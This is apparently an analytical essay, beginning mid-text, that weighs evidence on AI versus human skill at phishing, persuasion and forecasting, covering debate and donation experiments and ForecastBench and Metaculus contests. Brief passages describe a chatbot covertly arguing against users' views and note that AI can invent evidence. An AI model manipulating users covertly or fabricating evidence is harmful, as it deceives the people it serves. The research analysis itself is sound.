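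Clicks shouldn't be the only measure. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a study of about 9,000 university employees, used a system that also logged whether people entered their login details. A new study could record that someone had typed a password without storing it, and count how many people reported the email before anyone entered one. A single report can let a security team block an attack for everyone, so an AI that gets more clicks but also more reports may be less dangerous than one that gets fewer of both.

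## Persuasion: do humans and AI compete on equal terms?

Researchers have tested persuasion far more rigorously than phishing. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI and several kinds of skilled people, including debaters, tried to persuade participants from the same pool, and AI was more persuasive. The fairness of the comparison is disputed because AI's messages were more than five times as long as the debaters' and arrived almost instantly.

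Earlier comparisons were closer. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found language models more persuasive than crowd workers who could earn a bonus for persuading well. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled the studies available at the time and found an average AI lead of 0.02 standard deviations. The p-value of 0.53 implies a confidence interval of about 0.06 either way, so AI and humans were very close on average. Results differed greatly between studies. The model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message together accounted for 82% of that variation, although with so few studies some of that fit may be due to chance.

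AI also performed about as well as experienced debaters. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran 100 Oxford-style debates between 20 of them and Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024. Five raters judged each debate without knowing which debater was the AI. The AI won 51.2% of the votes (256 of 500) and ranked 6th of 21 by average score. If every vote were independent, the confidence interval would be 47% to 56%, but people who rate the same debate tend to agree, so the true interval is wider. The raters scored the AI higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on convincingness and evidence. The model was nearly two years old when the paper appeared, so the result is a poor guide to what AI could do by 2026.

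### AI against five groups of people

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The first version of their paper, from June 2026, was titled *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. The November version narrowed the title to text-based dialogue, which describes what they tested more fairly.

In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Each rating was the average of three answers on the 0 to 100 scale. Participants were randomly assigned to a human, an AI or the control chat. They exchanged messages for two to ten turns, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. If people who start at 40 finish at 54 after talking to the AI and at 41 after the control chat, the AI's effect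 is 13 points.

| Human group | Persuaders | Effect over control | AI's lead (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The random laypeople were crowd workers paid £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth. The selected laypeople had made it through a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 crowd workers, a selection method similar to the one used for superforecasters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

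The organisers gave the strongest humans plenty of help. The debaters voted on the ten proposals everyone would argue about, had three weeks' notice, and spent about eight paid hours on research. For each conversation they earned £15 multiplied by the ratio of their effect to AI's, which came to about £8.50 on average, and the four most persuasive won between £250 and £1,000. Canvassers earned £140 an hour and could win the same prizes, but they had only a week's notice and no paid time to prepare.

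Defenders of contests recommend comparing AI with a graded series of human groups like this one. The choice of group is important in other comparisons but hardly matters here, since the humans' effects ranged from 4.7 to 9.7 points, while AI's was about 13 or 14. Using canvassers rather than debaters as the experts makes AI's lead larger.

Despite their experience, the canvassers did no better than amateurs who had won a few rounds of an online tournament. But canvassers usually talk to people face to face, and here they had to type to strangers, so their score may be a poor measure of how persuasive they are in person.

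Averages could also hide a few exceptional individuals. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, 4.0 points below AI. Each debater held fewer than 20 conversations in the first experiment, so the statistical model pulls individual estimates towards the group's average to reduce the effect of luck. Using the same model, Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that fewer than one in 1,000 new persuaders from any of the groups would beat AI.

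That prediction is less certain than the averages because it depends on how much persuaders differ. The researchers' model showed no spread among the elite debaters, so they used the standard deviation for all groups combined, 0.7 points. Their figures for selected laypeople imply a spread of about 2 points. If debaters varied that much, perhaps one in 200 would beat AI, and a search through thousands of debaters might find several. They would be too rare to change the comparison with experts as a group, but these data can't establish that AI is more persuasive than the best human persuader.

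AI led on all ten proposals, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who started out opposed, at 8.7 points for the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 for the 75th. This is probably partly because people who already agree have less room to move, but opponents are also the people a propagandist most needs to reach.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

After the debaters lost, the researchers tried to close the gap, first by inviting them back to practise against the AI. A coaching tool showed the debaters the AI's instructions, how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and what the AI would have written at any point. Until then, they had received no feedback on their persuasiveness. After the coaching, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1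 points.

The other attempt gave the AI a debater's handicap. In the first experiment debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to do it, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues now made the AI wait about 92 seconds and aim for an average of 51 words. Models don't follow word limits closely, so the researchers set a new target each day:

*ℓ* = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

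Here *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned conversations finished. If a model has averaged 60 words halfway through, its target for the rest is (51 − 30) / 0.5 = 42 words, which brings the overall average back to 51. Individual messages could still be longer or shorter than a debater's.

The slowed AI then tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points. The same AI at full speed beat the slowed version by 4.2 points (CI 2.8 to 5.5), about the same as its margin over the coached debaters.

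### Is speed an unfair advantage or part of the skill?

Someone who wants to know whether AI argues better than people will see the slowed version as the relevant test. When AI had the same number of words and the same time as a coached debater, its arguments persuaded people no more than the debater's did. On this reading, AI did better in the main experiment because people type more slowly. Debaters typed about 34 words a minute. In a typical conversation of six turns, their replies took nine and a half minutes in total, so participants paired with a debater spent most of their 14 minutes waiting.

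Some of the rules made this worse for humans. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop people from pasting in AI-written text, so a debater with eight hours of notes had to retype every fact. A real campaigner could send a prepared paragraph with one click. Persuaders also couldn't type while waiting for an answer.

On the opposite reading, the AI's speed and the length of its replies are as much a part of the system as its knowledge, and nobody running an influence campaign would make it wait 92 seconds and write less. The full-speed result is therefore the better measure of how far a propagandist could move people in a quarter of an hour of text.

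The second reading is better for measuring danger, at least where the conversation takes place in text. The slowed test is still valuable because it indicates where the AI's lead might disappear. If the lead comes from producing text quickly, it should shrink wherever people can also communicate quickly.

The tie also applies only to champions, the strongest human group. Subtracting 4.2 points from AI's full-speed effect of 13.9 leaves the slowed version at about 9.7, which is 5 points above random laypeople and nearly 3 above canvassers. These comparisons run across separate experiments, and nobody has tested the slowed AI directly against either group. Still, they suggest that AI is more persuasive than ordinary people and working canvassers in written argument even when slowed, and that only its lead over champions depends on speed.

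Slowing the AI may even have understated its skill. The researchers kept the strategy that had worked best in earlier research, supplying a lot of information, which suits a 294-word message better than a 51-word one. A fair contest of short messages would require finding the best strategy for that length, which good debaters do by instinct.

The experiment couldn't remove one other inequality. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person, but an instant, faultless 300-word answer strongly suggests an AI. They rated the slowed AI 7.5 points more human-like than the fast one. Suspecting that they were talking to an AI could increase its lead if people defer to machines, or reduce it if they distrust them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so this suspicion probably matters less than the AI's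 speed.

### Does AI win by supplying more facts?

The researchers attribute the effect of speed to faster persuaders fitting in more facts. Full-speed AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Across the groups of humans and versions of AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and humans was no longer statistically significant.

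Slowing the AI also lowered participants' ratings in the way this explanation predicts. Ratings of argument strength and of how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points, while ratings of enjoyment and of how well the AI understood them fell by 6 or 7.

The numbers fit less well on closer inspection. Coaching raised the debaters' claims per conversation by 1.6, or 54%, which means they went from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, the gap between coached debaters and the full-speed AI implies that each doubling adds about 1.4 points. Coaching should then have added about 0.9 points, close to the 1.0 that the researchers measured. But slowing the AI from 37 claims to 12 should have reduced its persuasion by only about 2.3 points, and it fell by 4.2.

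The slowed AI also made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive, so the debaters may have been slightly more persuasive per claim. When the researchers included the slowed AI in their analysis, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, with a confidence interval from −0.1 to +3.0. Long waits, missing explanations or a loss of attention could account for the rest of the persuasiveness the slowed AI lost.

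An experiment on conspiracy theories gives stronger evidence that facts matter, because it included conversations without them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed, changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the AI | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Fall in belief, points out of 100 |
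|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,226 | 26.2 | 10.9 |
| Short replies | 588 | 17.7 | 13.8 |
| Told to inform, not persuade | – | – | 11.6 |
| Told to persuade without facts or reasoning | – | – | 3.8 |

Removing the evidence cut the effect by about two-thirds, but Costello and colleagues detected no reduction when they halved the length. The second result seems to contradict a simple rule that more is better, but it is compatible with the rule being either true or false. The short version still made more claims than Hackenburg's slowed AI and several times as many as the debaters, and it replied instantly. On the logarithmic pattern above, cutting claims by a third would weaken the effect by less than a point, and the interval for the short version runs from 1.5 points weaker to 6.9 points stronger than the standard one. The result still suggests that relevance matters and that an AI can change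 people's minds without large amounts of text.

Costello and colleagues think people might persuade about as well as AI if they could supply comparable evidence. People could get that evidence from an AI, so the strongest human persuader would be a person using one. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test people using AI.

Making more claims doesn't necessarily make a persuader more accurate, either. In the researchers' automated fact-checking, some AI models were more accurate than the human groups and others were far less accurate. Inventing evidence can be even faster than looking it up.

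### Donations, and what is left months later

People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, whose fundraisers had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6.

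In the November version, AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus over the control chat, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6, or 21 pence against 7 pence per person. The June figures were 17.2 and 6.4 points, which is why some articles say AI was nearly three times as effective and others say more than three times. The ratio is unstable because the canvassers' effect was barely distinguishable from zero, with a June interval of 0.0 to 12.8 points. The difference between AI and the canvassers is safer to quote, and its June interval was 6.4 to 15.1 points.

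This result matters because skill at changing opinions might not carry over to changing behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, tested whether effects on attitudes predict effects on behaviour. According to the later paper's summary, the two can be unrelated, and conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act. The researchers therefore gave the fundraising AI different instructions, telling it to explain what a donation achieves. AI's lead over the canvassers thus comes from a strategy chosen for the purpose using earlier research, whereas the canvassers relied on their own training in an unfamiliar medium.

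No one tested a slowed AI on donations, so it is unknown whether the canvassers would have matched it at equal speed or whether AI was better at asking for money in some other way. Participants rated AI above the canvassers on all seven fundraising techniques in the questionnaire, including the six that nobody had told it to use. They may have rated it higher on everything just because they liked the conversation more.

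In September 2026 the researchers invited all the participants back, typically ten months after the first two experiments and about five months after the last two. AI's effect on opinions had shrunk by roughly six-sevenths, to 1.9 points, and the humans' effect had shrunk to 0.4. The researchers also gave participants in the fundraising experiment a new £1 bonus, and could no longer detect any effect on donations. They hadn't preregistered the follow-up, and people who took part in it may differ from those who didn't.

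*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reported an earlier experiment in which between 36% and 42% of the effect of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on people's opinions remained after one month. If the effect kept fading at that rate, almost nothing would be left after five months, let alone ten. The surviving 1.9 points suggest that most of the change disappears early and a small part lasts, though the two experiments used different models and participants.

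How much this fading matters depends on the harm. A fraudster only needs the victim to stay convinced until the payment goes through, and a campaign can time its messages for the last week before a vote. Someone who wants to shift a country's opinions for years would have to keep talking to people, and no one has yet measured whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

### Outside a paid text chat

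All these participants had agreed to spend a quarter of an hour discussing politics with a stranger, and were paid about £12 an hour for it. Most targets of persuasion haven't agreed to take part. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion without that agreement. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

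| | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

If the groups were roughly equal in size, each had about 1,050 members, and a shift of 0.034 standard deviations would be hard to distinguish from zero. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument.

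This is good evidence about chatbots that wait for an opening, but weaker evidence that covert persuasion fails when it happens. Users ask a chatbot about recipes and spreadsheets far more often than about economic policy, so the covert version may have had few chances to persuade. In the formula for expected harm, the open conversation shows that *p*, the chance of success per attempt, can be high, while the eight-week result may reflect a low *a*, the number of attempts. An operator who steered conversations towards the subject would make more attempts but be easier to notice. The open conversation also came last, so any change in opinion presumably had little time to fade before the researchers measured it.

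The experiment had no human persuaders, so it doesn't show whether AI has overtaken them, but it does limit what follows if AI has. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the easy part and argues that getting a person's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion would cost a political campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Those figures include the cost of reaching people, which AI doesn't reduce much. A saving of between a quarter and a half is useful to a campaign, but far smaller than the saving AI brings to writing phishing emails.

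Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and takes the lack of visible AI persuasion in real politics as a sign that success in studies doesn't transfer. That inference is too quick, because election results have many causes, and a shift of a point or two among the minority of voters who chat with a campaign's AI would be almost impossible to detect. Campaigns had also only just begun to use AI to talk with voters. In October 2026, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* described American campaigns experimenting with AI text messages, mainly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Their use of texts at least answers the objection that text conversations are an artificial setting.

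### Voice, face-to-face and other missing tests

Speech is the obvious next test because it removes most of AI's advantage in speed. People talk at around 150 words a minute, more than four times as fast as the debaters typed. An AI would need about two minutes to say its usual 294 words aloud, and few listeners would let it talk that long without interrupting. If AI leads because it produces more words, good debaters should be nearly as persuasive as AI on the telephone.

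*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these studies to compare AI and human callers. It examined real calls to borrowers who had missed a payment, using a randomised experiment and a comparison of borrowers just either side of a cut-off. AI was substantially less effective than human callers. Bringing in humans six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap, but a year later borrowers whom AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment. They were also more likely to miss later payments.

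This was a harder test than persuading people to give away part of a £1 bonus, since repaying a debt costs more. But the AI callers predate March 2025, so they are well behind the models that beat the debaters. Borrowers may also feel less bound by a promise to a machine, which would hinder AI in debt collection but not in arguments about pensions.

Large voice experiments are practical. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people spoke by phone with AI agents that tried to change their political views. The experiment tested whether a male or a female voice was more persuasive and found no difference overall. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations moved opinions by up to about one point on a scale from −5 to +5, even though nobody had told the AI to persuade. Neither experiment included human persuaders, but adding a group of debaters or canvassers to the first would have allowed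 a comparison between AI and humans.

Meeting in person might help humans more, through rapport and trust, but there is reason to doubt that it would help much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and another study in which attentive, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. To test AI face to face, organisers could ask trained speakers to repeat its words from an earpiece to some participants and argue unaided with others, so that listeners see the same kind of person in both cases.

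A better text experiment would speed up the humans as well as slow down the AI. Debaters could paste from notes, dictate instead of typing, or work in pairs, with one researching and the other writing. If they then matched AI at full speed, that would confirm that AI's advantage came from the quantity of text it produced, and a campaign could match it by hiring enough people. If they still lost, it would be hard to argue that AI had won only by typing faster. Another group of debaters should work with an AI assistant, since a serious campaign would give its debaters one.

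In these experiments, showing that humans and AI are equally persuasive takes a larger sample than showing that one is better. The coached debaters' 1,081 conversations gave an interval from about -1.65 to +1.65 points. Organisers would need roughly 2,000 conversations on each side to have an 80% chance of showing that two equal sides are within 2 points of each other, and more than 7,000 on each side to show that they are within 1 point. They should also preregister a follow-up after several months.

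Until someone runs such tests, the evidence shows only that AI working at its own speed had overtaken elite debaters in short text conversations with paid British participants by about November 2025. That date is inferred from the follow-up times of the first two experiments. If debaters matched a current model on the telephone, AI's lead would be limited to text. If they still lost when the model spoke no faster than they did, speed could no longer explain that lead.

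## Forecasting: does an old human baseline still count?

The best-known forecasting comparison measures the AI systems of 2026 against predictions that 39 superforecasters made on 21 July 2024, whereas in the persuasion experiments people and AI argued about the same topics in the same months. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the forecasting comparison on a benchmark called ForecastBench, and on 16 July 2026 it announced that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs smaller contests in which professionals and AI answer the same new questions, and these provide a check on the institute's method.

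### How ForecastBench works

AI models learn from text, so a test on past events may measure only what they have read. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *ForecastBench* by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. They release new questions every two weeks.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that each round now has 250 "dataset" questions and 250 "market" questions. Software generates the dataset questions from templates and public statistics. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than in an average month of the preceding year. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people have already bet on the answer or estimated it. One asked whether the US would report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026. The two kinds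 count equally towards the overall score.

In 2024 the superforecasters answered 200 questions of both kinds. Their median forecast, which is the human baseline, beat the best AI of the time (p < 0.001). Dataset questions ask about several dates, from a week to ten years ahead, so some of the superforecasters' answers cannot be scored until 2034. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the questions scored so far lean towards short-term, data-rich topics, which suit AI.

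### Comparing scores on different questions

A forecaster who gets easy questions will have a better Brier score than an equally good one who gets hard questions. ForecastBench therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. On market questions, the difficulty is the market's own squared error on the day the forecasts were due. With a forecast *p*, a market price *m* and an outcome *o*, the adjusted score is

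(*p* − *o*)² − (*m* − *o*)²

If an event happens after the market gave it 70% and a forecaster gave it 80%, the forecaster scores 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. Lower is still better, and a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) applied this rule to the 57 market questions from 2024 that now have answers. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market had 0.100, so the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.017. Dominus is a pseudonym, but the data are public and the post explains how to recompute every figure.

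Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how other forecasters did on them. Suppose superforecasters scored 0.12 on one set of questions and an older AI scored 0.17. On a later set, the older AI scored 0.14 and a new AI scored 0.09. The superforecasters and the new AI each beat the older AI by 0.05, so the method rates them as equal, even though they never answered the same question.

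This works only if the older AI was as skilled on the later set as on the earlier one. If its knowledge had gone out of date, the later questions would seem harder than they were, and the new AI would seem better than it was. The institute therefore leaves out models more than a year past the end of their training data. No single model can then connect July 2024 with mid-2026, so the comparison needs a chain of models, and each link adds uncertainty.

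On market questions, the comparison assumes that markets are as accurate now as they were in 2024. If traders have improved, perhaps by using AI, the market price is harder to beat and the adjusted scores understate AI's progress. If an influx of casual gamblers has made prices less accurate, the scores overstate it.

The method also assumes that a forecaster's lead over the market is the same on hard questions as on easy ones. Dominus found that this is false for the average forecaster, who does best relative to the market when the price is near 50%. The effect is much smaller for strong forecasters, and correcting for it moves the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. In the institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by plain Brier score. The adjustment is clearly better than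 none, though a simulation can't include problems its designers didn't think of.

A simpler mistake is to compare an AI's score on the leaderboard with a human score from a different day. The leaderboard converts scores to a "Brier Index" from 0 to 100, on which higher is better, and the conversion depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions. In April 2026 Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* correctly reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August the superforecasters' index had dropped to 75.6. Their forecasts hadn't changed, but the questions had become harder on average, which lowered everyone's index.

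### The July 2026 announcement

The top AI system came from Cassi AI, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. The institute reported that AI had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and that Cassi's system now ranked above them on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events.

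The institute cautioned that the extrapolation from the 2024 forecasts grows less reliable with time, and that the results may shift as more questions are resolved. It also noted that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the data fit parity better than an AI lead.

The p-values behind the claim, 0.41 for Cassi and about 0.15 for xAI and Google DeepMind, don't rule out a gap. In Dominus's figures for market questions, Cassi's adjusted score was −0.022 and the superforecasters' was −0.017. If we treat the two scores as independent, since they come from different questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from Cassi being 0.020 worse to 0.029 better. In 2025, GPT-4.5 trailed the superforecasters by 0.020 in overall score, which Bastani and colleagues took as showing that humans were still ahead. A gap of that size could remain on market questions without the test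 detecting it.

Only new human forecasts can make the comparison much more precise. Even if Cassi answered an unlimited number of questions, the superforecasters' 57 questions would leave an uncertainty of about 0.017 either way. The superforecasters answered only 90 market questions in total, so waiting for the rest would reduce that uncertainty to about 0.013.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment replied eight days after the announcement. It sells superforecasts, so it has a commercial interest in denying parity, but its objections can be checked. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects to the frozen baseline, which can't show how superforecasters would do now, with two more years of practice and better tools. The institute concedes much of this in its own caveats.

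Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, with little chance to update their forecasts, citing research in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. The objection is partly right. The baseline is the group's median, which already cancels out many individual mistakes, but taking a median doesn't give the other forecasters a fact that only one of them noticed. ForecastBench therefore measures what superforecasters can do in a single attempt, and probably underestimates what a team of them would do for a client.

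The choice of questions is also a problem. Good Judgment notes that one "market" question asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and another whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases give any forecaster a good start on these questions. In Dominus's data, half of the market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%, which left a good forecaster little room to do better than the market.

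Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024 as evidence that superforecasters are still ahead. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they held their forecast of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s, and the Fed did cut rates. But a correct forecast of 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score on that question by only 0.0064. The Fed normally makes eight such decisions a year, so it would take many years of small gains like this to rule out luck.

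### Do the leading systems copy the market?

Copying is the most serious objection, because it could make AI look skilled at forecasting when it is only repeating human judgement. ForecastBench gives entrants in its main tournament the market price from about ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted exactly the price it had seen. GPT-4.5 led the AI models on market questions at the time, even though newer models had entered.

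Because the market had nearly settled so many questions, even an independent forecaster's predictions would have correlated highly with the prices. The exact matches are stronger evidence of copying. The July announcement concerned other systems and didn't mention the problem, so Good Judgment was right to raise it again.

A month later, Dominus calculated what a forecaster who did nothing but copy would score on market questions.

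| Forecaster | Brier Index, market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Copier using the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Copier using the older price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| The institute's own models, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| The institute's own models, without the price (median) | 51.5 |

Cassi scored well above both kinds of copier, so copying alone can't explain its result. But the institute's own models barely beat someone who answers 50% to every question when they weren't given the market price, and when they were, they did worse than if they had copied it exactly. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were also significantly less accurate than the market, even after a correction for the number of tests.

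The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% was "about right", so the fair question is whether AI or humans improved more on the same starting point. The evidence that either improved on it is fragile. After the correction for 527 tests, no entry significantly beat the price. Dominus still reports uncorrected p-values of 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters, because other people had singled out both beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's human comparison. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for its leaderboard position, which largely reflected the same forecasts, so part of its lead over the price is probably luck.

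The scores also can't show how a system reached its forecasts. A system that starts from the market price and corrects it can earn the same score as one that never uses the price, but only the second is useful to a client whose question no market covers.

### Fresh professionals every season

Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by recruiting people for each contest. Its ten "Pros" have excellent records on the site. In spring 2026 they and the AI forecasters, or bots, answered 99 of the same questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, which answers another of Good Judgment's objections. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots for the bot team using separate questions, so a bot couldn't get in through lucky answers in the contest.

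For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the bots gave probability *b* to what actually happened and the Pros gave it *h*, the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*). A score of 0 means both teams gave the true outcome the same probability. A score of −20 means the bots gave it about 18% less probability than the Pros did, such as 57% instead of 70%.

| Contest | Bot team's score | 95% CI |
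|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (worked out from the p-value) |

Until mid-2025 the bots showed no sign of catching up, and Metaculus gave a p-value of 0.00001 for the Pros' lead in the second quarter of that year. By spring 2026 the lead had almost gone. The series has no score for the second half of 2025, so it can't show whether the bots improved suddenly or gradually. Good Judgment's reply in July 2026 cited Metaculus as still finding the Pros ahead "by a large margin". That was true of the 2025 contests but not of the spring 2026 contest, whose results Metaculus published in September.

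The latest results, published on 1 December, are in Wilson (2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that the Pros led by 0.26 points, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. This is weaker evidence of a tie than the spring contest gave, even though the spring p-value was lower, at 0.49. The spring interval lies within 5 points of zero on both sides, and the summer one doesn't. The summer p-value is higher only because the estimate was closer to zero. If we pool the two contests, the bots' score is about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. That is good evidence that any remaining gap is far smaller than in 2025, but it doesn't show which side is ahead.

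The two teams' forecasts have also become more alike. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the standard deviation of the score across questions fell from about 42 points to 18. Better bots would explain this, but the Pros may also have changed. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the Pros do this, the contests compare AI with people who have AI help, and a near-tie is stronger evidence of AI's ability than it would be against people working unaided.

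The result also depends on the choice of measure. In spring the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions. If each question were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen only about 1% of the time. Counted by wins, the Pros clearly beat the bots, but the average scores were nearly equal because many of the bots' wins were larger. The average is the better measure for most uses, since one confident mistake can outweigh several small advantages.

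Humans last clearly won a contest in the second quarter of 2025, and AI has yet to clearly win one. ForecastBench's results for May to July 2026 are consistent with this, even though its method has different weaknesses. AI may already have overtaken humans, but neither the contests nor ForecastBench can show when.

### Teams and individuals

Metaculus also ranks bots and Pros individually, and humans look stronger in that ranking. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring 2026. In summer, four Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, according to Wilson.

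These rankings are consistent with the team results, because combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots more than the Pros. In spring, most bots were well behind most Pros individually, but the two teams' combined forecasts were almost equally accurate. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weak bots. In summer, the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

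Individual rankings also depend more on luck, because there are so many entrants. The spring ranking used total points, so it penalised bots for missing questions, which is a real fault in a forecaster but a different one from poor judgement. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, averaged a higher score than six of the Pros but came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions.

The team contest is the better guide to whether AI can match the best human forecasts, because anyone who can afford one bot can usually afford several. The individual ranking is more relevant to someone choosing between one professional and one bot. In summer 2026, that person would still have done slightly better with one of the four leading Pros, though nobody could have known in advance who they would be.

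Open tournaments add little to this. The blogger Alexander noted in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that humans took the top two places in a recent Metaculus Cup and an AI from the company Preseen came third. In the next Cup, bots held five of the top ten places by August 2026. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, says such tournaments are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests. Each Cup has only about 50 questions, and the entrants are self-selected.

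### What a fair rematch would need

The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, but it appears not to have published any results by early December. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), which draws on conversations with people at the institute, still cited the July post as evidence that AI had caught up on ForecastBench.

The new round would help most if AI and superforecasters answered the same questions on the same day, because the organisers could then compare their scores without adjusting for difficulty or relying on a chain of older models. They should choose the AI systems beforehand by their performance on other questions, as Metaculus does, and use enough questions to support a claim of parity. If scores vary as much between questions as they did in Metaculus's spring contest, the organisers would need nearly 400 questions,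 four times as many as in spring, for an 80% chance of showing that two equal teams are within 3 points of each other. They would need even more if several questions depended on the same election or war.

To settle the dispute over working conditions, researchers could randomly assign superforecasters to work alone, in teams that discuss and update their forecasts, or in teams that also use AI. The AI systems should be allowed to update their forecasts too. If AI matched the superforecasters who worked alone but lost to the teams, Good Judgment would be right that the 2024 baseline was too low. If teams with AI beat both AI alone and teams without it, people would still be improving the forecasts.

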